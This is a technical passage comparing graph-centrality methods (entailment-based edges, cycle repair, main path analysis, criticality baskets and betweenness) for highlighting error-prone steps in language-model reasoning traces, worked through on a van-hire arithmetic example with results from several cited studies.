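An entailment classifier is a small language model that takes two pieces of text and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Jaulmes and Alam (2026), in *LCoT-GV*, use one to avoid calls to a large model. For each new step, they assemble a pool of possible parents that includes the last 30 steps on the current branch and every step that no other step has used yet. The classifier compares the new step with each candidate, together with a few steps of context from the candidate's branch. They then link the new step to the three candidates with the highest entailment scores and the two with the highest contradiction scores, provided those scores are above 0.7. Building a graph took up to three minutes on an older data-centre graphics card.

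This method has trouble with steps that combine several premises. The total in S8 does not follow from the rental, the insurance or the fuel cost alone, so a strict classifier would reject all three edges. The added context helps only if it contains the missing premises. The cap of three supporting parents would also leave out one term of a four-term sum. Jaulmes and Alam did not compare their edges with edges drawn by people, but they used the graphs to predict whether final answers were right. On science and coding questions, their method beat an earlier one based on language-model annotation, but on competition mathematics it lost by 7 to 11 percentage points. They attribute the loss to language models' difficulty with mathematical inference.

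Attention can supply edges without an annotator. Lee and colleagues tested whether the attention-suppression scores from *Thought Anchors* could recover the edges in their own graphs of QwQ-32B's mathematics traces. The scores beat random guessing, but they were not significantly better than linking each step to the few steps just before it. Distance between steps seems to explain most of the overlap. The two graphs are therefore not interchangeable, though this doesn't make the attention graph wrong, since it measures influence on the model's next words rather than what a reader would call a premise. Linking each step to its nearest neighbours is also a useful baseline for other methods because it is trivial to compute.

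### Cycles and how to remove them

Merging restatements can create cycles. Suppose that after S6 the model writes, "20 at 0.20 per km means 100 km, the distance we had before." Merging this step with S3 adds an edge from S6 back to S3.

A route from the problem to the answer can now go round the cycle any number of times, so scores that depend on the number of routes or the length of the longest one no longer make sense: there are infinitely many routes, and none is longest. Betweenness and PageRank can still be computed, but they describe a graph in which S3 is downstream of itself.

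The usual way to remove a cycle is to delete its weakest edge. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* measures an edge's weight by combining the annotator's confidence with the overlap in wording between the two steps, and deletes the edge with the lowest weight in each cycle. Banfi and colleagues do something similar when they look for an efficient route through a trace. They visit steps whose premises they have already visited, and delete the weakest blocking edge only when no such step is left. If two edges are equally weak, they delete one that supplies background information before one that represents an inference. In their other analyses they keep the cycles as a record of the model returning to earlier work.

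In the van-hire trace, deleting the edge from S6 to S3 restores the original graph. But if the annotator happened to give the edge from S3 to S6 a lower strength, that edge would be deleted instead. S6, the check, would then become a premise of S3, the distance it was checking. S6 would have six downstream nodes and S3 would have five, so a count of downstream nodes would fail the second van-hire test.

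A safer repair uses the order in which the steps were written. When a restatement is merged with its original, one can keep the restatement's outgoing edges and drop its incoming ones. Every remaining edge then runs from a node to one that first appeared later, so the graph has no cycles, and the repair doesn't depend on accurate edge strengths. It does lose some information, because a later step that confirms the original no longer points to it. Collapsing the whole cycle into a single node also removes it, but then no score can rank the steps inside that node.

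### Graphs of many traces and of hidden states

Some published "reasoning graphs" are not dependency graphs. The same centrality formula can be applied to them, but the result means something different.

*Global CoT Analysis* pools about 1,000 traces that one model wrote for the same prompt. Sentences with the same meaning share a node, and each trace is a path through the graph. An edge means only that one sentence came directly after another. The graph holds some information, since it was about as good as Gemini 3 Pro, given 20 sample traces, at predicting how partial traces would end, though neither did very well.

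A central node in this kind of graph is a thought that many attempts pass through. In a graph of 1,000 attempts at the van-hire problem, "the rental is 120" would score very highly because nearly all of them would include it, even though almost no attempt would get it wrong. A reader could also see where the attempts divide, because "insurance is 12" and "insurance is 36" would be separate nodes. A graph of one trace can't show this division because it contains only the figure the model wrote.

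*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* pools five traces but keeps dependencies as edges. The method averages each edge's weight over the five traces, counting a missing edge as zero, and drops edges whose average is below 0.3. An edge found in only one trace averages at most 0.2, so it is always dropped. This suits the method's purpose, which is to write a better trace from what the five have in common. An overseer looking for the mistake in one particular trace would lose much of the evidence, because the filter removes unusual mistakes. A mistake that all five traces share would remain, with a high weight.

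Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, build their graph from a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes internally as it processes text. They average the vectors over each line of a trace, sort the lines from a whole dataset into 200 clusters, and draw edges between clusters in the order a trace visits them. Some clusters correspond to simple operations such as multiplying or adding, and one collects lines that begin with "Wait". Reasoning models' graphs had about five cycles per problem, counted from repeated visits to the same cluster. The model may just have multiplied, added and multiplied again, so a cycle of this kind is not the same as circular reasoning.

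High centrality here indicates a common type of operation. In the first version of the van-hire trace, S2 multiplies 12 by 3 and S6 multiplies 100 by 0.20. If both were in the multiplication cluster, they would be the same node and share one score, so neither could rank above the other.

### How well models draw graphs when the right answer is known

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* directly measures how reliable generated graphs are. It uses questions that need several linked lookups, or hops. For example, finding where a film's director was born takes two hops, one to identify the director and one to find the birthplace. The MuSiQue dataset supplies 2,417 such questions, each with two to four hops and a reference graph of sub-questions. The researchers also built reference graphs for 498 questions from the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset.

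They tested nine models on MuSiQue in three settings, each with less help than the one before:

- **Setting A:** the model gets the sub-questions, their answers and the source paragraphs, and supplies only the edges.
- **Setting B:** the model gets the sub-questions and paragraphs, and has to supply the answers, the supporting evidence and the edges.
- **Setting C:** the model gets the original question and the paragraphs, and builds the whole graph.

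| Model | A: edge F1 | B: edge F1 | B: answer F1 | C: steps recovered | C: edges recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.797 | 0.803 | 0.386 | 0.688 | 0.344 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.625 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.809 | 0.970 | 0.504 | 0.735 | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.465 | 0.801 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.419 | 0.863 | 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.579 | 0.878 | 0.745 |
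| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.674 | 0.861 | 0.692 |
| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.468 | 0.934 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.697 | 0.960 | 0.890 |

When given the steps, the better models make almost no mistakes in the edges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an edge F1 of 0.994 and gets every edge right for 98.6% of questions. When it has to build the whole graph (Setting C), its edge recall is 0.890. This figure isn't directly comparable to the F1, because it is a recall and counts an edge as recovered if any path connects the two matching steps. If only direct edges count, recall drops to 0.841.

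The Setting C figures also depend on how the model's sub-questions are matched to the reference ones. The researchers used embeddings with a similarity threshold of 0.85. Averaged over the nine models, the share of steps recovered was 0.836 at that threshold, but 0.913 at 0.75 and 0.504 at 0.95. Changing the embedding model affected the order of the models much less, so the table is more reliable for ranking the models than for measuring how well each one does.

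A model that draws edges well may still fill in the steps poorly. As Qwen3 grows from 8 to 32 billion parameters, its edge F1 in Setting A rises from 0.809 to 0.985, but its answer F1 in Setting B falls from 0.504 to 0.419. The results were similar when the researchers ran five of the models on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Qwen3-32B drew the best edges but Llama-3.1-70B gave the best intermediate answers.

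Models recover fewer edges as questions require more hops. In Setting C, Llama-3.1-70B recovers 0.780 of the edges at two hops, 0.480 at three and 0.340 at four, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls only from 0.920 to 0.814. Even four hops is far shorter than a reasoning trace, with its dozens or hundreds of steps, many of which lead nowhere. Annotators of traces do have the advantage that the steps are already written out, as in Setting A. The F1 of 0.646 that Lee and colleagues measured on whole traces is probably a better guide to their accuracy, though newer annotators may well beat it.

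#### Missing terminal edges and shortcuts

In Setting A, the two smallest models left out an edge into the final answer (a missing terminal edge) on about 46% of questions. Much of this was due to the prompt, whose sample output had no edge into the final answer. The models copied that pattern despite an instruction not to. When the sample included the edge, the share of disconnected graphs fell from 47.2% to 1.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 47.4% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

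Llama-3.1-70B made shortcut errors on 19.2% of questions, compared with 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the correct graph runs from step 1 to step 2 to the answer, a shortcut error omits one of these edges and connects step 1 directly to the answer.

Both errors can badly distort a centrality score. If the annotator leaves out the edge from S8 to A in the van-hire graph, no path reaches the answer, so a score that counts paths to the answer is zero for every step. If it replaces the edge from S7 to S8 with one from S5 to S8, the graph still has twelve edges and looks reasonable, but S7 becomes a dead end. Superfluous edges also distort path counts, even when every necessary edge is present. Small error rates add up over long paths. If an annotator finds each edge 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it finds every edge in a given ten-edge path only 35% of the time.

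#### Replacing correct edges with generated ones

To see how much the errors affect results, the same study then uses the graphs to calculate a confidence in each possible final answer. Its method samples ten answers to each sub-question for every combination of answers to the steps before it, turns the frequencies into probabilities, and combines them along the edges. With correct edges, this separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than plain repeated sampling did, with an AUROC (the chance that a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one) of 0.795 against 0.766. When the final answer was wrong, the error began at the step with the lowest confidence in 70% of cases, although with so few steps per question a random guess would often be right too.

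The researchers next replaced the reference edges with ones that Llama-3.1-70B had generated. They discarded graphs with structural faults such as cycles and examined the 446 valid graphs that differed from the reference. The F1 of the final answers fell from 0.657 to 0.599, and the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.738. A model that only read the edges as part of its prompt had almost the same F1 with either set (0.622 and 0.620), presumably because it could ignore a bad edge. Its AUROC fell from 0.714 to 0.689, slightly more than the first method's. A centrality score is more vulnerable to bad edges than either method because it is computed from the edges alone.

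### Merge nodes

A merge node is a step where two or more lines of reasoning come together, like S7 and S8. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* isolates the effect of merge nodes by comparing three-hop questions with and without one. In Setting C, the models find the steps but connect them less accurately when there is a merge. Qwen3-32B recovers 0.842 of the steps either way, but its share of recovered edges drops from 0.692 to 0.477 with a merge. For Llama-3.1-70B the share drops from 0.517 to 0.370, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 0.888 to 0.863.

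Llama-3.1-70B had little trouble merging two simple facts. It recovered 0.976 of the edges on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that look up two facts and compare them, but only 0.308 when it first had to follow a chain to reach each fact. An annotator has to keep track of where each chain ends, and can easily draw an edge from the middle of a chain instead.

Merge nodes also tend to score highly on centrality, because they have at least two incoming edges and lie on every path along the lines of reasoning that meet there. In the van-hire graph, all four paths from the problem to the answer pass through S8. Annotation errors are therefore most likely in the part of the graph that most influences the ranking.

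Missing an edge into a merge node can affect the centrality of the step it comes from more than that of the merge node. If the annotator misses the edge from S2 to S8, S8 still has three edges and still lies on every path to the answer. But S2, which contains the error in the first version of the trace, no longer has a path to the answer and falls below S6 on degree. Only two of the ten steps in the van-hire graph are merge nodes, so a second annotator could recheck all their incoming edges with a fraction of the work needed to redraw the graph.

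## Main path analysis

Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced main path analysis in 1989. They worked with the network that Garfield's group had derived from Asimov's history of DNA, but they scored the links instead of the papers. They suspected that the most heavily used chain of citations would be the main stream of the literature. The method counts how many paths run through each link, then joins links with high counts into a path from the start of the network to its end.

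Researchers have since applied main path analysis to many literatures and to patents. *Order in Innovation* (2023) lists studies of batteries, semiconductors and peer review. No published study seems to apply it to a model's reasoning trace, so the case for doing so rests on worked examples and evidence from other networks. Its main attraction is that it gives the overseer a connected argument to read. A list of high-scoring steps from different parts of a trace would not help the people in Chen and colleagues' survey who could not connect premises to conclusions.

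### Counting the paths

The simplest count is the search path count (SPC), the number of source-to-sink paths that pass through an edge. Listing every path can take exponential time, but Batagelj found a way to avoid it. A path that uses the edge from *u* to *v* consists of a path from the source to *u*, the edge itself, and a path from *v* to the sink. Any path to *u* can be combined with any path from *v*, so

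N(u, v) = N⁻(u) × N⁺(v)

where N⁻(u) is the number of paths from the source to *u*, and N⁺(v) is the number from *v* to the sink. N⁻ is 1 at the source, and at every other node it is the sum of N⁻ over the nodes that point to it. N⁺ is 1 at the sink, and at every other node it is the sum of N⁺ over the nodes it points to. One pass through the steps in the order the model wrote them gives every N⁻, and a pass in reverse gives every N⁺. Each pass uses each edge once, so the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of edges. Batagelj needed about a minute on a personal computer for 3.8 million US patents with 16.5 million citations between them. *Bibliometric Patterns and Concept Evolution Trajectories in research publications* (2022) calls this method a breakthrough for the field.

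The van-hire graph has four paths from P to A. One goes through S1, one through S2, one through S3, S4, S5 and S7, and one through S3, S6 and S7. Two paths lead from P to S7 and one leads from S7 to A, so the edge from S7 to S8 has a count of 2 × 1 = 2. A node's count is N⁻(v) × N⁺(v), which is 4 for S8.

The total count on the edges entering a node equals the total on the edges leaving it. An edge from *x* to *v* has the count N⁻(x) × N⁺(v). Since the N⁻(x) for all nodes *x* that point to *v* add up to N⁻(v), the counts on the edges into *v* add up to N⁻(v) × N⁺(v), and the same argument gives the same total for the edges out of *v*. For example, two paths enter S3, and one leaves it for S4 and one for S6. Dividing a count by the number of paths in the whole graph gives the chance that a path picked at random passes through that node or edge.

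Hummon and Doreian used two broader counts. The search path link count (SPLC) counts paths that start at any node and end at the sink. The search path node pair count (SPNP) counts paths that start and end at any node. Batagelj showed that the SPC algorithm can compute both if edges are added to the graph. SPLC needs an edge from an artificial source to every node, and SPNP also needs one from every node to an artificial sink. A node's SPNP is the number of paths that end there multiplied by the number that start there, counting the node on its own as a path. Three paths end at S6 (one from P, one from S3, and S6 on its own) and four start there, so its SPNP is 12.

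| Step | SPC | SPLC | SPNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, rental | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| S2, insurance | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| S3, distance | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| S4, fuel needed | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| S5, cost of that fuel | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| S6, check | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| S7, fuel cost | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| S8, total | 4 | 13 | 26 |

All three counts rank S3 above S6 and so pass the second van-hire test. None ranks S2, the insurance error, above S6, the harmless check. SPC ties them, while SPLC and SPNP rank S6 higher because it has more steps before and after it. Hummon and Doreian's remaining index, the node pair projection count, multiplies the number of nodes upstream by the number downstream. It is largest in the middle of a network, and it even ranks S5 (16) above S3 (14).

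SPC, SPLC and the node pair index (SPNP) gave almost the same results on the citation networks that Batagelj tried. He tentatively recommends SPC for its convenient properties, such as conservation of flow. Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff (2008), in *Main-path analysis and path-dependent transitions in HistCite™-based historiograms*, chose SPLC instead because they wanted to keep shortcuts. If step 2 uses step 1, and step 3 uses both, SPNP gives the edge from 1 to 2 a count of 2 and the shortcut from 1 to 3 a count of 1, so a search for the strongest edge drops the shortcut. SPLC gives both edges a count of 1 and keeps both. For a reasoning trace, dropping the shortcut may be better, since the annotator can easily have listed an indirect dependency as a direct one.

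### Searching for the main path

A local search starts at the source and, at each node, follows the outgoing edge with the highest count, or all such edges if several tie. In the van-hire graph, it first follows the edge to S3, which has a count of 2, while the edges to S1 and S2 each have a count of 1. The edges to S4 and S6 then tie, so the search follows both, and the two paths meet at S7. The result includes every node except S1 and S2.

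A global search selects the complete path whose edge counts have the largest sum. Project planners use the same calculation, called the critical path method, to find the chain of tasks that determines when a project can finish. Here the selected path is P, S3, S4, S5, S7, S8, A, with a weight of 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 11. The path through S6 has a weight of 10, and the paths through S1 and S2 have a weight of 6 each.

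Local search can commit to a branch too early. In the literature on self-organizing maps, a type of neural network, Batagelj found that local search followed the strongest link out of a 1987 paper into a branch that soon ended, while global search found the more active branch. The same thing happened with the US patents.

Global search has its own bias towards wordiness, because each extra edge adds to the sum. The fuel calculation beats the check only because it has one more step. If the model had written the check as three short steps instead of one, the main path would have run through the check, with a weight of 12. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* collapses unbranched chains into "super-nodes", which would merge S4 and S5 and make the two fuel paths tie. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) goes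 further and forbids separate nodes for pure calculation, so an arithmetic error would not have its own node.

John Liu and Louis Lu proposed key-route search in 2012 because both older searches can miss important edges. The user chooses how many top-ranked edges to start from, wherever they are in the graph, and the search extends each one back to the source and forward to the sink. The top three edges in the van-hire graph run from S8 to A, from P to S3 and from S7 to S8. A search from these three edges leaves out S2. The other nine edges all have a count of 1, so adding the next tier returns the whole graph.

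In the first version of the trace, therefore, an overseer who reads only the main path will see a correct fuel calculation. They might still catch the insurance error if they reach S8 and ask where the 36 came from, but the score gives them no reason to ask. The method works much better on the second version, because the wrong distance is in S3, the first step after the problem, and the reader reaches it almost immediately.

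### What a redundant check does to the counts

S3 has a higher SPC than S2 only because the model checked its fuel cost. Without S6, the graph would have three paths, and S1, S2 and S3 would each be on one of them. The check adds a second path through S3 and S7, which reduces S2's share of the paths from 1/3 to 1/4. A redundant check therefore raises the path count of the branch it checks and lowers the share of every other branch.

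The effect compounds when the model checks several results in a row. If it works out ten successive results in two ways each, the number of paths through that branch doubles ten times, to 1,024. A branch that the model never checked still has one. An overseer would often prefer the opposite ranking, since nobody has looked twice at the unchecked branch. (There is something to say on the other side, because a model may check the results it is least sure of, and then a high count would be a sign of risk.)

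SPC handles redundancy inside the checked branch sensibly. S5 and S6 could each replace the other, and both have a count of 1. S3, where the two calculations separate, and S7, where they meet, have higher counts. An error in S3 gets past the check, so S3 deserves more attention than S6.

SPC counts paths the same way wherever they meet. This makes sense at S7, where either input is enough, but not at S8, which needs all three. S2 is on only a quarter of the paths, yet the sum can't be computed without it.

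### Extra edges

Another annotator could reasonably include the edges from P to S4, S5 and S6 that are missing from the van-hire graph, which would raise the number of paths from four to seven.

| Step | SPC with 12 edges | Share | SPC with 15 edges | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 |
| S3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2/7 |
| S5 | 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 3/7 |
| S6 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/7 |

S6 now ranks above S2 and ties with S3, so SPC fails both tests even though the reasoning has not changed. SPNP still ranks S3 above S6, by 20 to 16, but S5 overtakes both with 24. Batagelj proves that adding edges can never lower a count, so S2 falls in the ranking only because the other counts rise.

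At the extreme, an annotator might link every step to every later one. A path through such a graph can visit or skip each of the *n* − 2 nodes between the source and the sink, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² paths, and each of these nodes lies on half of them. With ten nodes, there are 256 paths, and every step from S1 to S8 has a count of 128. SPLC and SPNP also give these steps equal scores, so none of these scores can help an overseer choose between them. The global main path visits every step in order.

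Real graphs are much sparser, but small errors can still matter because path counts multiply along the trace. Banfi and colleagues ask their annotator about every pair of steps, so wrongly linking 1% of the pairs in a 62-step trace would add about 19 edges. Their categories also include background knowledge, comments on an earlier step, and steps that plan or check the reasoning, so a user must decide which of these to count as part of a path.

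Stricter instructions help to some extent by leaving less room to add shortcuts. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* tells the annotator to list only direct dependencies and to leave out any with a confidence below 0.3. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* requires every listed premise to be necessary.

Abandoned attempts raise another problem. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) instructs its annotator to include every failed attempt and to start each new attempt from the step where it branched off. A failed attempt then has no path to the answer, so its SPC is zero. But the usual procedure for citation networks joins every dead end to an artificial sink, which in a trace could make a long failed attempt the main path. The answer should therefore be the only sink, at least when the aim is to find errors that affected it.

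### Tests on artificial and real networks

Researchers used main path analysis for more than thirty years without much theory behind it. Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, accept that nobody can prove it captures the course of innovation. Many case studies support it, but they point out that journals are biased against negative results, which makes that support hard to interpret. They therefore turn to geometry for a test with a known right answer.

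They placed the nodes in space so that a straight line runs from the source to the sink, then measured how closely each path follows it. A free particle moves in a straight line, and they conjecture that information also moves most easily along the most direct route. They tested the longest path, meaning the one with the most edges, along with SPC and a new variant, search path entropy (SPE). SPE replaces each edge's count with its natural logarithm, which reduces the influence of very large counts. In the van-hire graph, a count of 1 becomes 0, and the two fuel paths tie at 2.77.

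#### Lattices and random points

The first network was a regular three-dimensional grid, with edges along each axis, running from the corner (0, 0, 0) to (15, 17, 19). Every path has 51 edges, so there was no separate longest path to test. The SPC main path was on average 0.487 grid units from the diagonal, and the SPE path 0.485. A path built by picking each next node at random averaged 3.82. A path built by using the geometry to pick the next node nearest the diagonal averaged 0.483, hardly better than the main paths.

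For a less regular network, Price and Evans scattered points at random in a square. Each point had edges to the points above and to the right of it within a set distance, about 22 points on average. The table gives the average distance from the diagonal, in units of the typical spacing between neighbouring points.

| Number of nodes | SPC main path | SPE main path | Longest path | Path that knows the geometry |
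|---|---|---|---|---|
| 502 | 1.40 | 1.51 | 1.74 | 0.11 |
| 5,002 | 2.86 | 3.49 | 3.99 | 0.13 |
| 15,002 | 4.01 | 4.69 | 5.06 | 0.13 |

They call the three paths "remarkably good approximations" to the straight line, given that the methods use no geometry. That seems a little generous, because the paths' distances from the line grow with the size of the network, and in the largest network the path chosen using the geometry is thirty times closer. They also note that a random path stays surprisingly near the diagonal in this model, so the test separates good paths from bad ones less clearly than the grid does.

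The claim that the methods resemble one another has better support. In networks of about 100,000 nodes, the longest path and the SPE main path both averaged 622 edges and the SPC main path averaged 609, compared with 143 for a random path. SPC is slightly biased toward nodes with many edges.

Even if the geometric result is sound, it may not carry over to traces. It assumes that the most direct route is the important one, and a trace has no obvious space in which to draw a straight line. For example, the insurance in S2 is one of three things the model must add to solve the problem, so it is not a detour.

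#### Overflow and rounding

Path counts quickly become enormous. In one random network of 250,002 nodes, the weight of the SPC main path had 422 digits, while the standard number format on most computers is exact only for whole numbers up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. Of the 22 real networks that Price and Evans studied, 18 needed software for larger integers. Batagelj had the same problem years earlier, when SPNP exceeded 20 digits on two citation networks, and switched to a number format with a larger range but only 19 or 20 significant digits.

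Most traces are far smaller than these networks, but their path counts can still overflow. A fully linked trace of 66 steps would have 2⁶⁴ paths, one more than the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Python handles integers of any size by default, so the problem is easy to avoid there.

Rounding errors are harder to notice. On one three-dimensional grid, ordinary arithmetic gave up to 58 nodes on the best SPE paths, whereas exact arithmetic gave 54, on two tied paths. The risk arises at diamonds, where a path splits in two and rejoins. The two sides can have equal or almost equal weights, so a rounding error or the order in which the program stores the nodes can decide which side is on the main path. Traces in which a model keeps checking its results contain many diamonds.

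Scores from different graphs are also hard to compare. Price and Evans generated 500 random networks of 5,002 nodes each with the same settings, and the weight of the SPC main path ranged from 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁶³. An overseer could not sensibly set one SPC threshold for all traces, although using shares, ranks or logarithms would reduce the problem.

### Criticality and baskets

Price and Evans object to single paths more generally, because many other paths are usually almost as good. They propose scoring every node by how close it comes to being on the best path. For this they use a node's height *h*, the length of the longest path from the source to the node, and its depth *d*, the length of the longest path from the node to the sink. If *H* is the length of the longest path in the whole graph, the node's criticality is

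c(v) = H − h(v) − d(v)

A criticality of 0 means the node is on a longest path. Despite the name, a higher value means a less central node. Path lengths can be sums of SPC or SPE weights, but the simplest version counts edges.

In the van-hire graph, *H* is 6. S6 has a height of 2 and a depth of 3, so its criticality is 1. S1 and S2 each have a height of 1 and a depth of 2, so their criticality is 3. Every node on the main path has a criticality of 0. Criticality passes the second test because it ranks S3 above S6, but it fails the first more clearly than SPC does because it ranks S2 joint last.

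Work on language models already uses one component of this score. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) measures a step's depth by the longest path to the answer and looks for signs of that depth in the model's internal activity. It avoids the shortest path partly because that path could skip premises that are jointly necessary for a conclusion.

Criticality is robust to some annotation errors. Adding the edges from P to S4, S5 and S6 leaves every value unchanged, because a shortcut cannot lengthen a longest path. A mistaken edge between two separate branches is more likely to change the values. If the annotator wrongly made S3 depend on S2, the longest path would run through S2, and S2's criticality would fall from 3 to 0. In a fully linked trace, every node has a criticality of 0.

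A basket is a chosen fraction of the nodes, taken in order of increasing criticality. Price and Evans compared baskets with main paths in their 22 real networks, which ranged from 39 nodes to 3.8 million. The networks covered scientific papers, patents, US Supreme Court decisions, documents leading to the approval of eight vaccines, and software dependencies.

| Network | Nodes | SPE main path in the zero-criticality set | SPC main path in the zero-criticality set | SPC main path in the 5% basket |
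|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patents | 3,774,753 | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Physics journals | 527,271 | 100% | 61% | 100% |
| Ebola vaccine | 153,448 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Supreme Court | 25,378 | 100% | 74% | 99% |
| Dengue vaccine | 15,284 | 65% | 5% | 41% |
| Computer science preprints | 10,352 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Python packages | 215 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| DNA history | 39 | 100% | 100% | 15% |

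The nodes with zero criticality included the whole SPE main path in 20 of the 22 networks. They covered the SPC main path less reliably, including at least 94% of it in half of the networks, but a basket of 5% of the nodes usually covered the rest. Price and Evans conclude that there is "little reason to persist" with SPC or SPE for routine work. Longest paths are easier to compute, don't require enormous integers and find much the same nodes.

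This is good evidence that the methods agree, but weaker evidence that any of them finds the important papers, because in the real networks the standard of comparison is the main path itself. If main paths omit an important paper, a basket could score 100% and omit it too.

Scale is another obstacle. Only 201 of the 153,448 nodes in the Ebola vaccine network have zero criticality, which narrows the search, but in the van-hire graph seven of the ten nodes have zero criticality. If a trace mostly proceeds one step after another, its longest path will include much of the text, and the zero-criticality set may save the overseer little reading. A fixed percentage doesn't suit small graphs either. Five per cent of the 39-node DNA network is fewer than two nodes, and the basket covers only 15% of the main path.

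A basket is still better than a single path because the overseer can choose its size. In the van-hire graph, a 70% basket contains exactly the main path, and an 80% basket adds the redundant check in S6. Only the full graph includes S2, so the overseer would have to read everything to find the insurance error.

### What flows through a trace

Users of main path analysis often say that it traces the flow of knowledge. Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff separate this flow in citations into two processes. Diffusion runs forwards, as a paper's claims spread to later papers. Codification runs backwards, as a later author decides which earlier work to treat as the basis for a new paper. Lucio-Arias and Leydesdorff wanted to follow diffusion, so they reversed the citation links to draw their main paths.

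Both ideas have a counterpart in a trace. The model carries the 100 km from S3 forward into S4 and S6 and multiplies it by a different rate in each. In S7, the model refers back to S5 and S6 as its basis by describing the fuel cost as "the same either way". An annotator who draws edges from the text mostly records this backward-looking account. The direction of the arrows doesn't make the account a record of what influenced the model, and Lee and colleagues found little match between annotated edges and influence measured through attention.

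The largest difference between a reasoning trace and a scientific literature is how independently the links are made. Thousands of authors decide what to cite, so a heavily traversed route through a citation network reflects many separate, if imperfect, judgements. A single model writes a trace, and usually a single annotator draws its edges. If the model habitually checks its arithmetic, a step can lie on many paths without many separate judgements that it is important.

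Even in citation networks, strong connections don't guarantee a single line of thought. Batagelj used SPC to divide the US patents into closely linked groups, which he expected to correspond to themes. Most patents in the largest group concerned liquid-crystal displays, but another group of 38 patents began with fibre optics and ended with packs of plastic bags.

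## Betweenness

Betweenness counts only the shortest paths between every pair of steps, whereas the search path count uses only paths from the problem to the answer. Linton Freeman introduced betweenness in 1977 for social networks, where a person who stands between others can help or hinder their communication. Brandes (2001), in *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, also credits a 1971 report by J. M. Anthonisse. Freeman's version ignored the direction of links, and White and Borgatti (1994) extended it to directed networks in *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs*.

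### Definition and algorithm

In a directed graph, the betweenness of a node *v* is

B(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths from *s* to *t*, and σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through *v*. The sum covers every ordered pair of other nodes with a path from *s* to *t*. If two shortest paths tie, a node on one of them gets half a point for that pair. Researchers often divide the total by (n − 1)(n − 2), where *n* is the number of nodes, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

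The formula makes sense if whatever matters in the network travels by the shortest route. Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991), in *Centrality in valued graphs*, say that the original measure assumes this about information passing between people. The formula also gives every pair of nodes the same weight. *Centrality and network flow* argues more generally that centrality measures carry implicit assumptions about how traffic moves. A parcel takes one route to one address, whereas a model can use a result in a reasoning trace in several later steps at once.

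Before 2001, the fastest known methods for computing betweenness took time proportional to *n*³. Brandes found a faster one, which repeats the following procedure with each node in turn as the starting node *s*.

1. Search outwards from *s*, one edge at a time, and record each node's distance from *s*.
2. During the search, count the shortest paths to each node by adding up the counts of its predecessors, meaning the nodes that come just before it on those paths.
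3. Work back from the most distant nodes. Each node *w* passes to each predecessor *v* the amount (σₛᵥ / σₛᵥᵥ) × (1 + δ(w)), where σₛᵥ and σₛᵥᵥ are the numbers of shortest paths from *s* to *v* and to *w*, and δ(w) is what *w* has itself received.
4. Add what each node other than *s* has received to its betweenness.

When P is the source in the van-hire graph, S8 receives 1 from A. Two shortest paths lead from P to S8, one through S1 and one through S2, so each of these two steps receives ½ × (1 + 1) = 1 from S8.

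The whole calculation takes time proportional to *nm*, where *m* is the number of edges. Brandes ran it on a network of 4,259 drug users with 61,693 links in 448 seconds on a computer of the time. Earlier analyses of that network had covered at most 494 people. A reasoning trace is smaller and sparser, so computing time hardly matters.

### Scores in the van-hire trace

The table gives the betweenness of each step before and after two changes to the graph. One change removes the redundant check in S6, and the other adds a shortcut edge from S3 to S8.

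| Step | Original graph | Without S6 | With an edge from S3 to S8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, rental | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| S2, insurance | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| S3, distance | 4 | 3 | 4.67 |
| S4, fuel needed | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| S5, cost of that fuel | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| S6, check | 4 | – | 2 |
| S7, fuel cost | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| S8, total | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Betweenness fails both van-hire tests on the original graph. S6, which the model could have left out, scores four times as high as S2, which contains the insurance error. S6 also ties with S3, which contains the wrong distance in the second version. An overseer who checked the steps from highest score to lowest would start with S7 and S8, both correct given their inputs.

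S6 scores well because it is on a shortcut through the fuel branch. The route from S3 to S7 takes three edges through the main calculation but only two through S6, the check. S6 therefore gets full credit for the routes from P to S7 and from S3 to S7, S8 and A, which gives it 4 points. Without S6, S4 and S5 would each have scored 4 points more. S2 gets only half a point each for the routes from P to S8 and from P to A, because equally short routes pass through S1.

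A longer check would not solve the problem. If the model had spread the check over three steps, the shortest route would run through S4 and S5 again, but the last two steps of the check would score 6 each because they would lie between its first step and everything downstream. Betweenness counts every pair of steps equally, so a long branch scores higher just by having more steps to connect, and the insurance branch has only one step.

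### Why shortest paths suit reasoning badly

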